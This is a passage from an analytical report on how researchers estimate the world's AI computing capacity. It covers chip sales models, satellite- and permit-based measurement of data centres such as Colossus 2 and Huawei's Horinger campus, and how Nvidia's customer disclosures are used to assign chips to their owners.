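The result is sensitive to Broadcom's margin. If the newest TPU, the v7, costs $5,000 to make, Google pays $10,000 at a margin of 50% and about $14,300 at 65%, so $1 billion buys either 100,000 chips or about 70,000. The evidence on the margin is indirect. In early 2024 Broadcom's chief executive suggested that custom chips could earn about as much as the company's other products, then around 75%. The bank UBS later estimated 55%, and in 2026 the chief executive rejected a suggestion of 45–50%. Epoch AI puts the v7's price at $12,000, and other outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

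The production shares are even less well supported, since they depend largely on conversations with experts. The researchers can compare their prices with those of other analysts, but Google has published no total like Huang's against which they could check the number of chips.

AMD's accounts fall between the two. AMD sells its AI chips directly but reports their revenue together with that of ordinary server processors. It disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, so the total for that year is known fairly well. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI had to assume that they made up 25–40% of $3.24 billion in data-centre revenue. The upper estimate is 60% above the lower one, even before accounting for uncertainty about prices.

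Amazon designs its own Trainium chips and uses them in its own data centres, so it has no sales to outside buyers to report. Epoch AI based its first estimate on two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic. It used satellite images and company statements to estimate that these sites held about 1 million Trainium2 chips. To estimate the world total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips was at these sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. It arrived at 2.5 million by the end of 2025 and was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million.

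On 5 February 2026 Amazon reported that "1.4 million chips" had landed, so the first estimate was about 1.8 times too high. The error was about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total published in January. A later version of the calculation, which assumes that the two sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of the total, gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure, with a suggested margin of about 10%. However, "landed" could mean delivered or running, and the figure seems to describe early February rather than the end of December.

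Epoch AI has no usable revenue figure for Huawei, so it combines other analysts' estimates. Huawei's main AI chips are the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, which is more than twice as fast.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Bloomberg | no figure | about 300,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 Ascend chips in all | |
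| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 |

Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's figures for the 910C because they were more detailed. The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, without the parts Huawei had obtained from abroad. SemiAnalysis's chip total is 15% higher than Bernstein's, but the total computing power is about 40% higher because the mix of chips differs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, with a 90% range of 450,000–620,000. That range looks too narrow, because Bernstein's numbers convert to about 390,000, well below the lower end.

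Cambricon, one of the smallest companies in the database, publishes its unit sales, which the others withhold. Its 2025 annual report gives 117,436 units sold across all products. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,000 small chips for devices outside data centres, which left 110,000 of the Siyuan 590, the company's main AI chip. Epoch AI didn't need a price to estimate the number of chips, so it could use the number to calculate the price, which came to about 58,800 yuan, just below the market prices in the Chinese press. The subtraction is questionable because it relies on a comparison of production and sales in 2024 that may partly reflect chips sold from stock, but it changes the total by only 6%. Each chip is equivalent to roughly a quarter of an H100, so together they add fewer than 30,000 H100-equivalents to the world total.

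The width of a published range is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence behind it. The next table shows estimates for the third quarter of 2025 from Epoch AI's January 2026 version.

| Chip | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,000 | 8,000–36,000 |
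| Huawei 910C | 150,000 | 125,000–175,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 575,000 | none |

The range for Huawei is about as narrow as the one for Nvidia, even though Nvidia publishes its revenue and Huawei's figures come from analysts who disagree with each other. According to a note beside the Huawei entries, the ranges should not be taken too literally. The estimate for Amazon, which turned out to be the least accurate, had no range.

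### How the unit changes the growth rate

Epoch AI's totals are in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak 8-bit speeds. For most chips, a different precision would give nearly the same ratio, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed of every chip. Using a different unit changes the comparison between chips more.

Chip counts miss improvements in each chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, but their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because more of them were powerful models. Comparing spending instead makes Google's share of the world's compute look smaller than it is, because Nvidia's price includes a gross margin of about 75%, while Google pays only Broadcom's smaller margin. Going by Epoch AI's data on performance per dollar,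 buyers spent about 20 times as much on Nvidia's B300 systems in the last quarter of 2025 as Google spent on the TPU v6e, but got only about 8 times the computing power.

Growth rates also differ because some describe the chips sold in a given period (a flow) and others describe all the chips sold so far (a stock). After a surge in sales, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for several years. Suppose companies sell 1 unit of computing power in the first year and 6 in the second, and sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, to 15 in the third year and 37.5 in the fourth. The stock at the end of each year is 1, 7, 22 and 59.5, so it grows 3.1-fold in the third year and 2.7-fold in the fourth.

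The real figures have followed a similar pattern. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia booked no revenue from its next chips, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

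An earlier Epoch AI trend showed faster growth, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1). Epoch AI described this as growth in total available capacity but fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so, like the newer figure, it measures growth in sales. Much of the difference between the two figures comes from the starting date, since the earlier trend includes the 2023 surge.

H100-equivalents also leave out memory and networks, which matter a great deal for inference. To generate each token, a chip has to fetch large parts of the model from memory, and if the model is spread over several chips, they have to exchange results. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for FLOP/s, memory and communication between chips.

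The index makes a large difference to measured growth. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's installed capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Measured by 8-bit speed, capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures describe a stock, so their ratio shows that the average unit of 8-bit speed had become about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. You's 2.5-fold figure describes a flow, so comparing it with the 4.6 would mix the effect of the index with the difference between a stock and a flow.

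| What grew | Flow or stock | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit computing power of chips sold | Flow | 2023 | about 6-fold |
| 8-bit computing power of chips sold | Flow | Since 2024 | about 2.5-fold |
| 8-bit computing power of all chips | Stock | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity to run agents | Stock | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold |

The last row is the best one for forecasting how many agents could run at once. It is less useful for estimating how large a training run could be, because training places different demands on memory and networks. This kind of index also depends on assumptions about the typical task, which may change as models do, whereas peak speed is listed on a specification sheet.

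### The latest totals and what they leave out

The January 2026 total of 15 million H100-equivalents was already somewhat out of date when it appeared, because the data for Nvidia and Google ended around the beginning of November. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* points out that these chips alone would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice New York City's average consumption. Including the rest of 2025 and later corrections, Epoch AI puts the total at about 20 million, more than 10 million of them sold that year. Extrapolating from that total at an assumed 2.6-fold growth a year gives about 32 million in the middle of 2026.

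Most of the 90% ranges in the database extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Applied to the total, that would give a range of 13 to 30 million at the end of 2025. The true range is probably narrower, because overestimates for some companies partly cancel out underestimates for others, and Nvidia, the best-documented company, accounts for more than 60% of the computing power. But the ranges cover only the uncertainties that the researchers thought to include, and the estimates for Blackwell and Trainium2 were both further off than expected.

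The database counts chips delivered and does not subtract those that have since failed or been scrapped. So far this has little effect on the total. Even if all of the roughly 900,000 A100s listed in the table as sold since 2022 had been scrapped, the 15 million figure would fall by less than 2%. The effect will grow if sales slow, because old chips will then make up a larger share of the stock.

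Chips waiting in storage are a bigger problem. When total delivered capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, a three-month delay between delivery and use means about 21% of it is not yet in operation. Nobody publishes the average delay, and it may vary if buildings or power connections are late.

Revenue-based estimates correctly exclude most unsold chips. For example, AMD took an $800 million charge in 2025 after new export controls stopped sales of a chip it had designed for China, and the chips it never sold do not appear in its revenue. TPU estimates are closer to a count of chips produced, so they may include some that have not yet reached a data centre.

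The list omits some chips. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, most of them probably much slower than an H100. Microsoft and the start-ups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova also have their own chips. Intel hoped to sell 200,000–250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications about equal to an H100's, but then wrote off $361 million of inventory, so it probably sold far fewer. Epoch AI believes that all the omitted AI chips amount to less than 10% of the world's computing power, partly because another company as large as AMD in this market would attract attention. This argument is convincing for companies that sell chips to others, but less so for those that make chips for their own use and have no reason to advertise the number. The list also excludes gaming GPUs, some of which people use for small AI projects.

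### Component supply as a cross-check

AI chips need inputs that only a few factories supply, which gives researchers another way to test the estimates. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers three of these inputs for 2024 to 2025: TSMC's most advanced silicon wafers (the discs from which chips are cut), TSMC's CoWoS process, which joins processors and memory in one package, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory inside the package. The researchers multiply the estimated number of chips by the amount of each input per chip, allow for failures in production, and compare the result with industry analysts' estimates of what the factories supplied.

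If the chips in the sales estimate would have needed more memory than the world produced, either the estimate is too high or the supply figure is too low. If they would have needed less, the result is harder to interpret, because the remaining memory may have gone into other products or into storage. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and an H200 has 141, so 100 million gigabytes would be enough for 1.25 million H100s or 710,000 H200s. Nvidia does not disclose the split between the two, so a memory total does not give a precise number of Hopper chips.

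Only the supply side of this comparison is independent of the sales estimates, and it too is largely analysts' work. The check is most useful for Google, which has not disclosed any chip counts. However, the TPU cost model already uses estimates of TSMC's packaging costs, so an error in those estimates could affect both sides. The components data do not cover Huawei or Cambricon, so they cannot be used to check one of the weakest estimates in the database.

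Such a check could have caught the overestimate of Trainium2 chips. According to Epoch AI, Morgan Stanley used CoWoS allocations to forecast in February 2025 that TSMC would make 1.1 million of the chips that year. The January 2026 database estimated 2 million for 2025 and another 500,000 for 2024. Using Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2025 would have lowered the total from 2.5 million to 1.6 million, much closer to the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed in February 2026.

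## Measuring data centres from satellite images, permits and voluntary lists

Sales estimates show roughly how many AI chips exist but not where they are, so researchers can look for the buildings that house them. A large AI data centre takes up a lot of land, needs a large power supply, and produces so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to be outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. In November 2025 Epoch AI launched a database of these sites, based on satellite images, permits and company statements. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

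### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI usually first learns of a data centre from a news report, a company announcement or a social media post, according to its *Methodology*. These sources may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because of their similarity to an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by accident, such as an Amazon and a Microsoft data centre close to one of Meta's.

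A data centre can look like a warehouse from above. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers* page, its researchers tell the two apart by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators along the walls, and an electrical substation. They count neighbouring buildings with the same hardware owner or operator as one data centre, usually if the buildings are less than 10 km apart.

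Permits add details that images cannot show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a company normally needs an air quality permit for them, and the application often gives their number and capacity, the planned buildings and the owner. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but increasingly it is much lower at the largest AI sites, so the researchers check it against other evidence.

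Permits also describe plans, which may differ from what is built. Colossus 2, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, gets its power from gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. In March 2026 Mississippi's regulator issued a permit for 41 permanent generators totalling about 1.2 gigawatts (GW). According to Cleanview, which tracks such projects, xAI had installed none of them by mid-May, but satellite images showed about 59 other turbines totalling roughly 1.3 GW. A search of Tennessee's permits alone would have missed the turbines.

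Researchers date each stage of construction by comparing images taken months apart. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, enough to show when a builder clears land or puts on a roof. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better. Images can also show that an announcement was premature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data centre that the firm Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its completion date from the third quarter of 2025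 to December 2026.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

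IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

site power = IT power × peak overhead of the building

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI assumes a peak overhead for the building of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information. Pilz and colleagues used 1.10, so the two estimates of a site's total power can differ by 27% even if both start from the same figure for the computers' power.

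Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in only one other case, and the model was almost exactly right there too. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. Errors at new sites are probably larger, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, which is a range of 71 to 140 MW for an estimate of 100 MW.

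Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and calculated 1.5 GW for a single building. They noticed the mistake because the figure was absurdly high for a building that size, but a smaller error of this kind could go unnoticed.

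For this reason, the researchers use several kinds of evidence where they can. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of power per building, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

### What owners later disclosed about Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is the best test of the method so far because its owner has made both public claims and legal disclosures about it. On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that the site was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI replied that its cooling equipment could handle only about 350 MW (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*).

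SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, later filed to sell shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, the filing lists a first cluster with about 110,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 210 MW of "compute power", and a second with another 110,000 chips and 220 MW. The two total only 430 MW, and the images suggest that the second started running around April. The filing therefore supports Epoch AI's estimate over Musk's announcement.

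The accuracy of the estimate is harder to judge. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the servers alone and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power for the first cluster. In September 2025 the site had 121 chillers, which Epoch AI judged sufficient for 200 MW, or 16% less. According to a database entry quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI already had the figure of 110,000 chips in 2025, partly from Musk's posts, so the number of chips does not test how well the images work.

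The current estimate of 946 MW of IT power also depends on the filing. SpaceX planned a further expansion of at least 220,000 chips and over 400 MW, which would bring the servers to 830 MW and IT power to 946 MW. Epoch AI concluded from images in June 2026 that the expansion was complete, because the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. The images confirm that the site could run at roughly this level, but the exact figure comes from the owner.

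The owner's figures do not fit together perfectly either. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, put the combined compute power of Colossus 2 and the older Colossus 1 at about 1.0 GW. Based on Epoch AI's figures and its interpretation of "compute power", the total was about 730 MW before the expansion and 1,130 MW after it. SpaceX may have counted part of the expansion early or used the term differently, but it did not define the term clearly enough to settle this.

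For Colossus 1, the local utility's figures provided a check on another clue, substation size. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst saw a new substation about the same size as one the utility had listed at 150 MW, and inferred that it could supply another 150 MW. The utility had announced the same amount for it. However, the older substation was carrying 142 MW, so size gives only an approximate figure. The analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so this was not a fully independent test of satellite methods.

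### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's compute from its IT power. It divides that power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and other equipment, then converts the number of chips to H100-equivalents. The result depends heavily on the type of chip, which outsiders often do not know. When the type is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, it assumes Blackwell B200s for a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025.

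The power figures for the H100 are well supported. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* page gives 139 MW of IT power for the site's first 100,000 H100s, or 1.39 kilowatts (kW) per chip. The formula from Pilz and colleagues gives almost the same figure, 1.42 kW.

For Blackwell, SpaceX's figures for the first cluster work out at 1.91 kW of server power per chip, or 2.18 kW with the additional 14%. The second cluster, which uses a later model, works out at 2.28 kW. Across all 440,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to Colossus 2, the average is 2.15 kW. Each is equivalent to about 2.53 H100s. The site's 946 MW could therefore support:

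946,000 kW ÷ 1.39 kW ≈ 680,000 H100s = 680,000 H100-equivalents

946,000 kW ÷ 2.15 kW ≈ 440,000 Blackwell chips ≈ 1.11 million H100-equivalents

Assuming Blackwell chips instead of H100s raises the estimate by a factor of about 1.6. The factor would be 2.5 if both chips used the same power, but each Blackwell needs about 55% more. Using the second cluster's 2.28 kW per chip for the whole site would lower the Blackwell estimate to 1.05 million, so the choice of chip affects the estimate much more than the remaining uncertainty about the chip's power use.

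The owner of Colossus 2 has disclosed its chip type. At a site where both the chip type and the power are uncertain, the errors multiply. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 and the analyst also assumes the wrong one of these two chips, the result could be off by a factor of 2.3.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Researchers have less information about AI data centres in China, where companies disclose little about them. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI sites in the country.

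The campus has three zones with almost identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so the researchers assumed they do not house powerful AI chips. Four apparently complete buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment, and the cooling model estimated their total IT power at 286 MW.

The researchers then checked which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which can appear when a fan is turning because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. The researchers concluded that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026. For the fourth, they used a local government notice from September and allowed three months to install the servers.

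Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page gives 170 MW for the three operating buildings and 216 MW for all four. The four-building figure is lower than 286 MW because Epoch AI assumed that about 76% of Huawei's racks are occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding development area. Images cannot confirm that rate for the campus itself. If the racks were full, the estimate of compute would be about a third higher.

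Cottier and Bye inferred the site's mix of chips from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay before use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the compute at Colossus 2. As a check, they calculated that the site would have used 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March, which seems plausible. But this check relies on the same sales estimate that determined the assumed mix of chips, and that estimate is one of the weakest in Epoch AI's database.

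The 90% range for Horinger's compute is wide, at 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but that is still only 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's compute. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7% of its compute, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

| | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 |
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 H100s | 139 MW | 100,000 | about 720 |
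| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | about 1,180 |

This comparison of single sites does not show how far behind China is as a country, since China could spread its chips over many smaller data centres. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The choice of measure can also change which site comes first. By November 2026 the site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2 in IT power, with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Cottier and Bye still ranked Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

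### TOP500 and the dataset of AI supercomputers

Before researchers counted data centres' cooling fans in satellite images, the usual source on large computers was the TOP500 list of supercomputers, published twice a year since 1993. Owners enter voluntarily by submitting their result in its speed test. Universities and government laboratories have good reason to take part, because a high ranking helps justify their public funding. Most companies with large AI clusters do not take part. They would have to interrupt their work to run the test, and the result would show rivals how much compute they have.

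The test is also a poor fit for AI clusters because it measures 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for physics simulations but not for most AI work. A machine designed for AI can therefore rank below one that would train a model much more slowly.

The dataset of Pilz and colleagues fills part of this gap because it includes AI supercomputers whose owners never submitted them to a list. A system qualified if, when it started operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. The researchers estimated the dataset's coverage at 10–20% by comparing it with chip production and sales.

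They found that the performance of the leading system doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. This result is more reliable than any total, because it depends on a few machines that attract a lot of attention and isn't affected by missing smaller ones. A larger secret system could still change it.

Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly since its data-centre database started:

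| Source | Date | Estimated share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | 2025 | 10–20% |
| Epoch AI's data centres | November 2025 | 15% |
| Epoch AI's data centres | September 2026 | 44% |
| Epoch AI's data centres | December 2026 | 46% (90% range 30–79%) |

Because its coverage rose from 15% to 44% between November 2025 and September 2026, the database cannot be used to measure growth in compute. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it grew about 2.2-fold over that period, while the compute in the database must have grown about 6.5-fold. Most of the increase in the database came from researchers catching up with existing or new capacity. The coverage shares also depend on the sales estimates, so if those are too high, true coverage is higher.

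### The missing sites and country shares

Epoch AI's method works best for large, new, purpose-built data centres. It can miss sites below 100 MW, which may add up to a lot of compute, and the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. It can also miss Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. These gaps lower the shares of countries whose chips are in many small or older sites. The effect on the American share is less clear. Local permits and news coverage make American sites easier to find, which raises the share, although Epoch AI partly corrects for this by accepting smaller sites abroad. But some of the missing Amazon buildings and older sites are also in the United States, which lowers it.

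The TOP500 has a clearer bias. It omits most company clusters, so it understates the American share of AI compute and overstates the shares of countries with large public supercomputers, such as Finland and Japan. It also understates China's share, because Chinese institutions have largely stopped submitting new machines.

The 1% threshold in Pilz and colleagues' dataset favours countries that concentrate their chips in large clusters. The leading system in early 2025 had 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of them to qualify. A country with 50 new clusters of 1,500 such chips each would have had 75,000 chips in total but a share of zero in the dataset. A country's share is also lower if its companies or government disclose little.

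Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI compute has ended up since 2022. This method does not require finding the data centres, so its results can be compared with estimates that do. The shares from Pilz and colleagues come from a summary reproduced by Human Progress.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
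| Customs and production records (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

The American shares are close, even though Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer dataset covers at most a fifth of the world's capacity. The share for countries other than the United States and China is nearly twice as large in the customs data, which is consistent with the supercomputer dataset missing smaller clusters in those countries. China's share is lower in the customs data, whereas secrecy about Chinese clusters would make it higher. This may be partly because the customs data run later and include more of the recent American building boom. Smuggling may also contribute, because customs records can miss smuggled chips or assign them to the wrong country.

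## Tracing chips to their owners and users

Satellite images can show that a data centre is running, but they rarely reveal who is renting the machines inside. Identifying the renters takes customer-level figures, which are the hardest to obtain because each one describes both a seller and a buyer, and either may object to publishing it. Researchers piece these figures together from company accounts, analysts' estimates, leaked documents and the prospectuses that companies must publish before selling shares to the public.

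### Nvidia's anonymous customers

American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue. The company must give the amount but need not name the customer, so Nvidia's accounts list a few large buyers without naming them.

| Period | Share of revenue from each direct customer above 10% | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 (to January 2024) | 13% | $60.9 billion |
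| Fiscal 2025 | 12%, 11%, 11% | $130.5 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 | 22%, 14% | $215.9 billion |
| First half of fiscal 2027 (to July 2026) | 16%, 15%, 13% | $177.8 billion |

The annual shares come from Nvidia's accounts and the half-year shares from EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Based on the half-year revenue Nvidia (2026) reported, its three largest buyers paid it about $78 billion in six months. Shares for single quarters can look different. In the three months to July 2025, two customers provided 23% and 16% of revenue, compared with 14% and 11% a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). In the same quarter of 2026, one customer provided 16%, but it is unclear from the published shares whether it was one of the three half-year buyers.

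These direct customers may be server makers rather than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Nvidia lists cloud providers among both its direct and its indirect customers, so a provider may buy some chips from Nvidia and others inside Dell servers. In that case, no figure shows the provider's full share. The rise in the largest direct customer's share from 12% to 22% could mean that one cloud provider bought far more chips, or only that one server maker won more of the assembly work.

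Nvidia's accounts imply that its largest customer in fiscal 2026 was American. That customer brought in 22% of revenue, or about $47.5 billion, while all customers headquartered in Taiwan together brought in only $42.3 billion. Customers in China and the rest of the world brought in even less. This rules out Foxconn, the Taiwanese server manufacturer, unless Nvidia counts a foreign group's American subsidiary as American. The buyer could still be either a cloud provider or a server maker. The 14% customer, at about $30 billion, could be American or Taiwanese.

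Figures for indirect customers would be more useful, but Nvidia has to estimate them from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. In its annual report for fiscal 2024, it estimated that one indirect customer accounted for about 19% of revenue. Two years later it disclosed only that some indirect customers each accounted for at least 10%. It added that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats the company as very likely OpenAI. Nvidia did not say whether "meaningful" meant more than 10%.

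### Countries and customer categories

Until late 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to the country where it billed the customer. A customer can have its invoices sent to a regional office in Singapore and its chips sent to Texas, so these figures did not reliably show where the chips went. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia switched to the country of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* preserves the original figures for fiscal 2025, which allows a comparison of the two methods.

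| Fiscal 2025 revenue | By billing location | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | included in "Other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Singapore was Nvidia's second-largest market when the company reported revenue by billing location. Under the new method, which uses customers' headquarters, Singapore and all other countries outside the top three together account for $4.4 billion. China's figure rose by almost half, which means that companies headquartered there had been billed at least $7.9 billion elsewhere.

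The new method identifies the buyer's nationality more reliably, but it doesn't show where the chips are either. A Chinese company may install its chips in Malaysia, and a Chinese server maker may sell its servers in Europe. Nvidia estimates how much its Taiwanese customers passed on to the United States and Europe, but up to $10 billion of its fiscal 2026 revenue still has no stated destination. To locate the chips, an export control official would need shipping addresses and then inspections.

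Nvidia has also changed how it groups its customers. Since May 2026 it has divided data-centre revenue between "hyperscale" customers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and everyone else. It first reported hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion for the quarter to April 2026, but three months later it reclassified part of its revenue and raised that figure to $43.1 billion. The reported hyperscale share for the quarter to January 2026 went from 54% to 68% without any change in the number of chips sold.

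secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives the latest split, with $60.1 billion, or 56%, from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from other customers in the quarter to October 2026. That 56% is a slight rise in concentration from the original 54% for January, but a steep fall from the revised 68%.

### Assigning chips to owners

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) divides estimated total chip sales among the companies that own the chips. TPUs and Trainium chips are easy to assign. All TPUs count as Google's because Google had not sold any to other companies by the end of 2025, and Trainium chips count as Amazon's. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia sells to many companies.

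To estimate large buyers' shares, the researchers started with Nvidia's remarks to investors. In most quarters of 2024 and 2025, Nvidia said its largest cloud customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. The researchers assumed that "large cloud service providers" meant Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and that "hyperscalers" meant those four plus Meta. They then used analysts' estimates to divide the total among these companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. The research firm Omdia estimated that 485,000 chips went to Microsoft and 224,000 to Meta in 2024.

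A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because large buyers get discounts. If they buy a fraction *h* of all chips and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, then the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*).

SemiAnalysis put the discount at 5–10%. With *h* at about one half, a buyer's share of the chips is 1.03 to 1.06 times its share of the revenue, so a buyer that provides 20% of the revenue gets about 21% of the chips. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the revenue shares.

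Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so the researchers had to extrapolate. At a constant 11% of Nvidia's revenue, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its investment budget on Nvidia chips in 2025 than in 2024. That seemed implausible during an AI building boom, so they raised its share to about 13%. They kept Microsoft at 21%, put Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and put Oracle at 7–8%.

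The researchers chose these shares to fit Nvidia's remarks, so the agreement doesn't validate them. One of the few outside checks comes from Meta, which announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. That is about 12.5% of estimated Hopper sales, close to Meta's assumed share, but Meta never confirmed that it had bought them. Epoch AI had also assumed a combined share of 53% for the five companies in the quarter to January 2026, whereas Nvidia's table, revised after its reclassification, gives 68% for hyperscale customers. If the table covers the same five companies, the dataset assigned them about $9 billion too little that quarter, though it may still be right if Nvidia moved other companies into the category.

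The evidence is thinner for AMD's chips. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, and the researchers extended that share to 2025 with a range of 30–60%. They assigned Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

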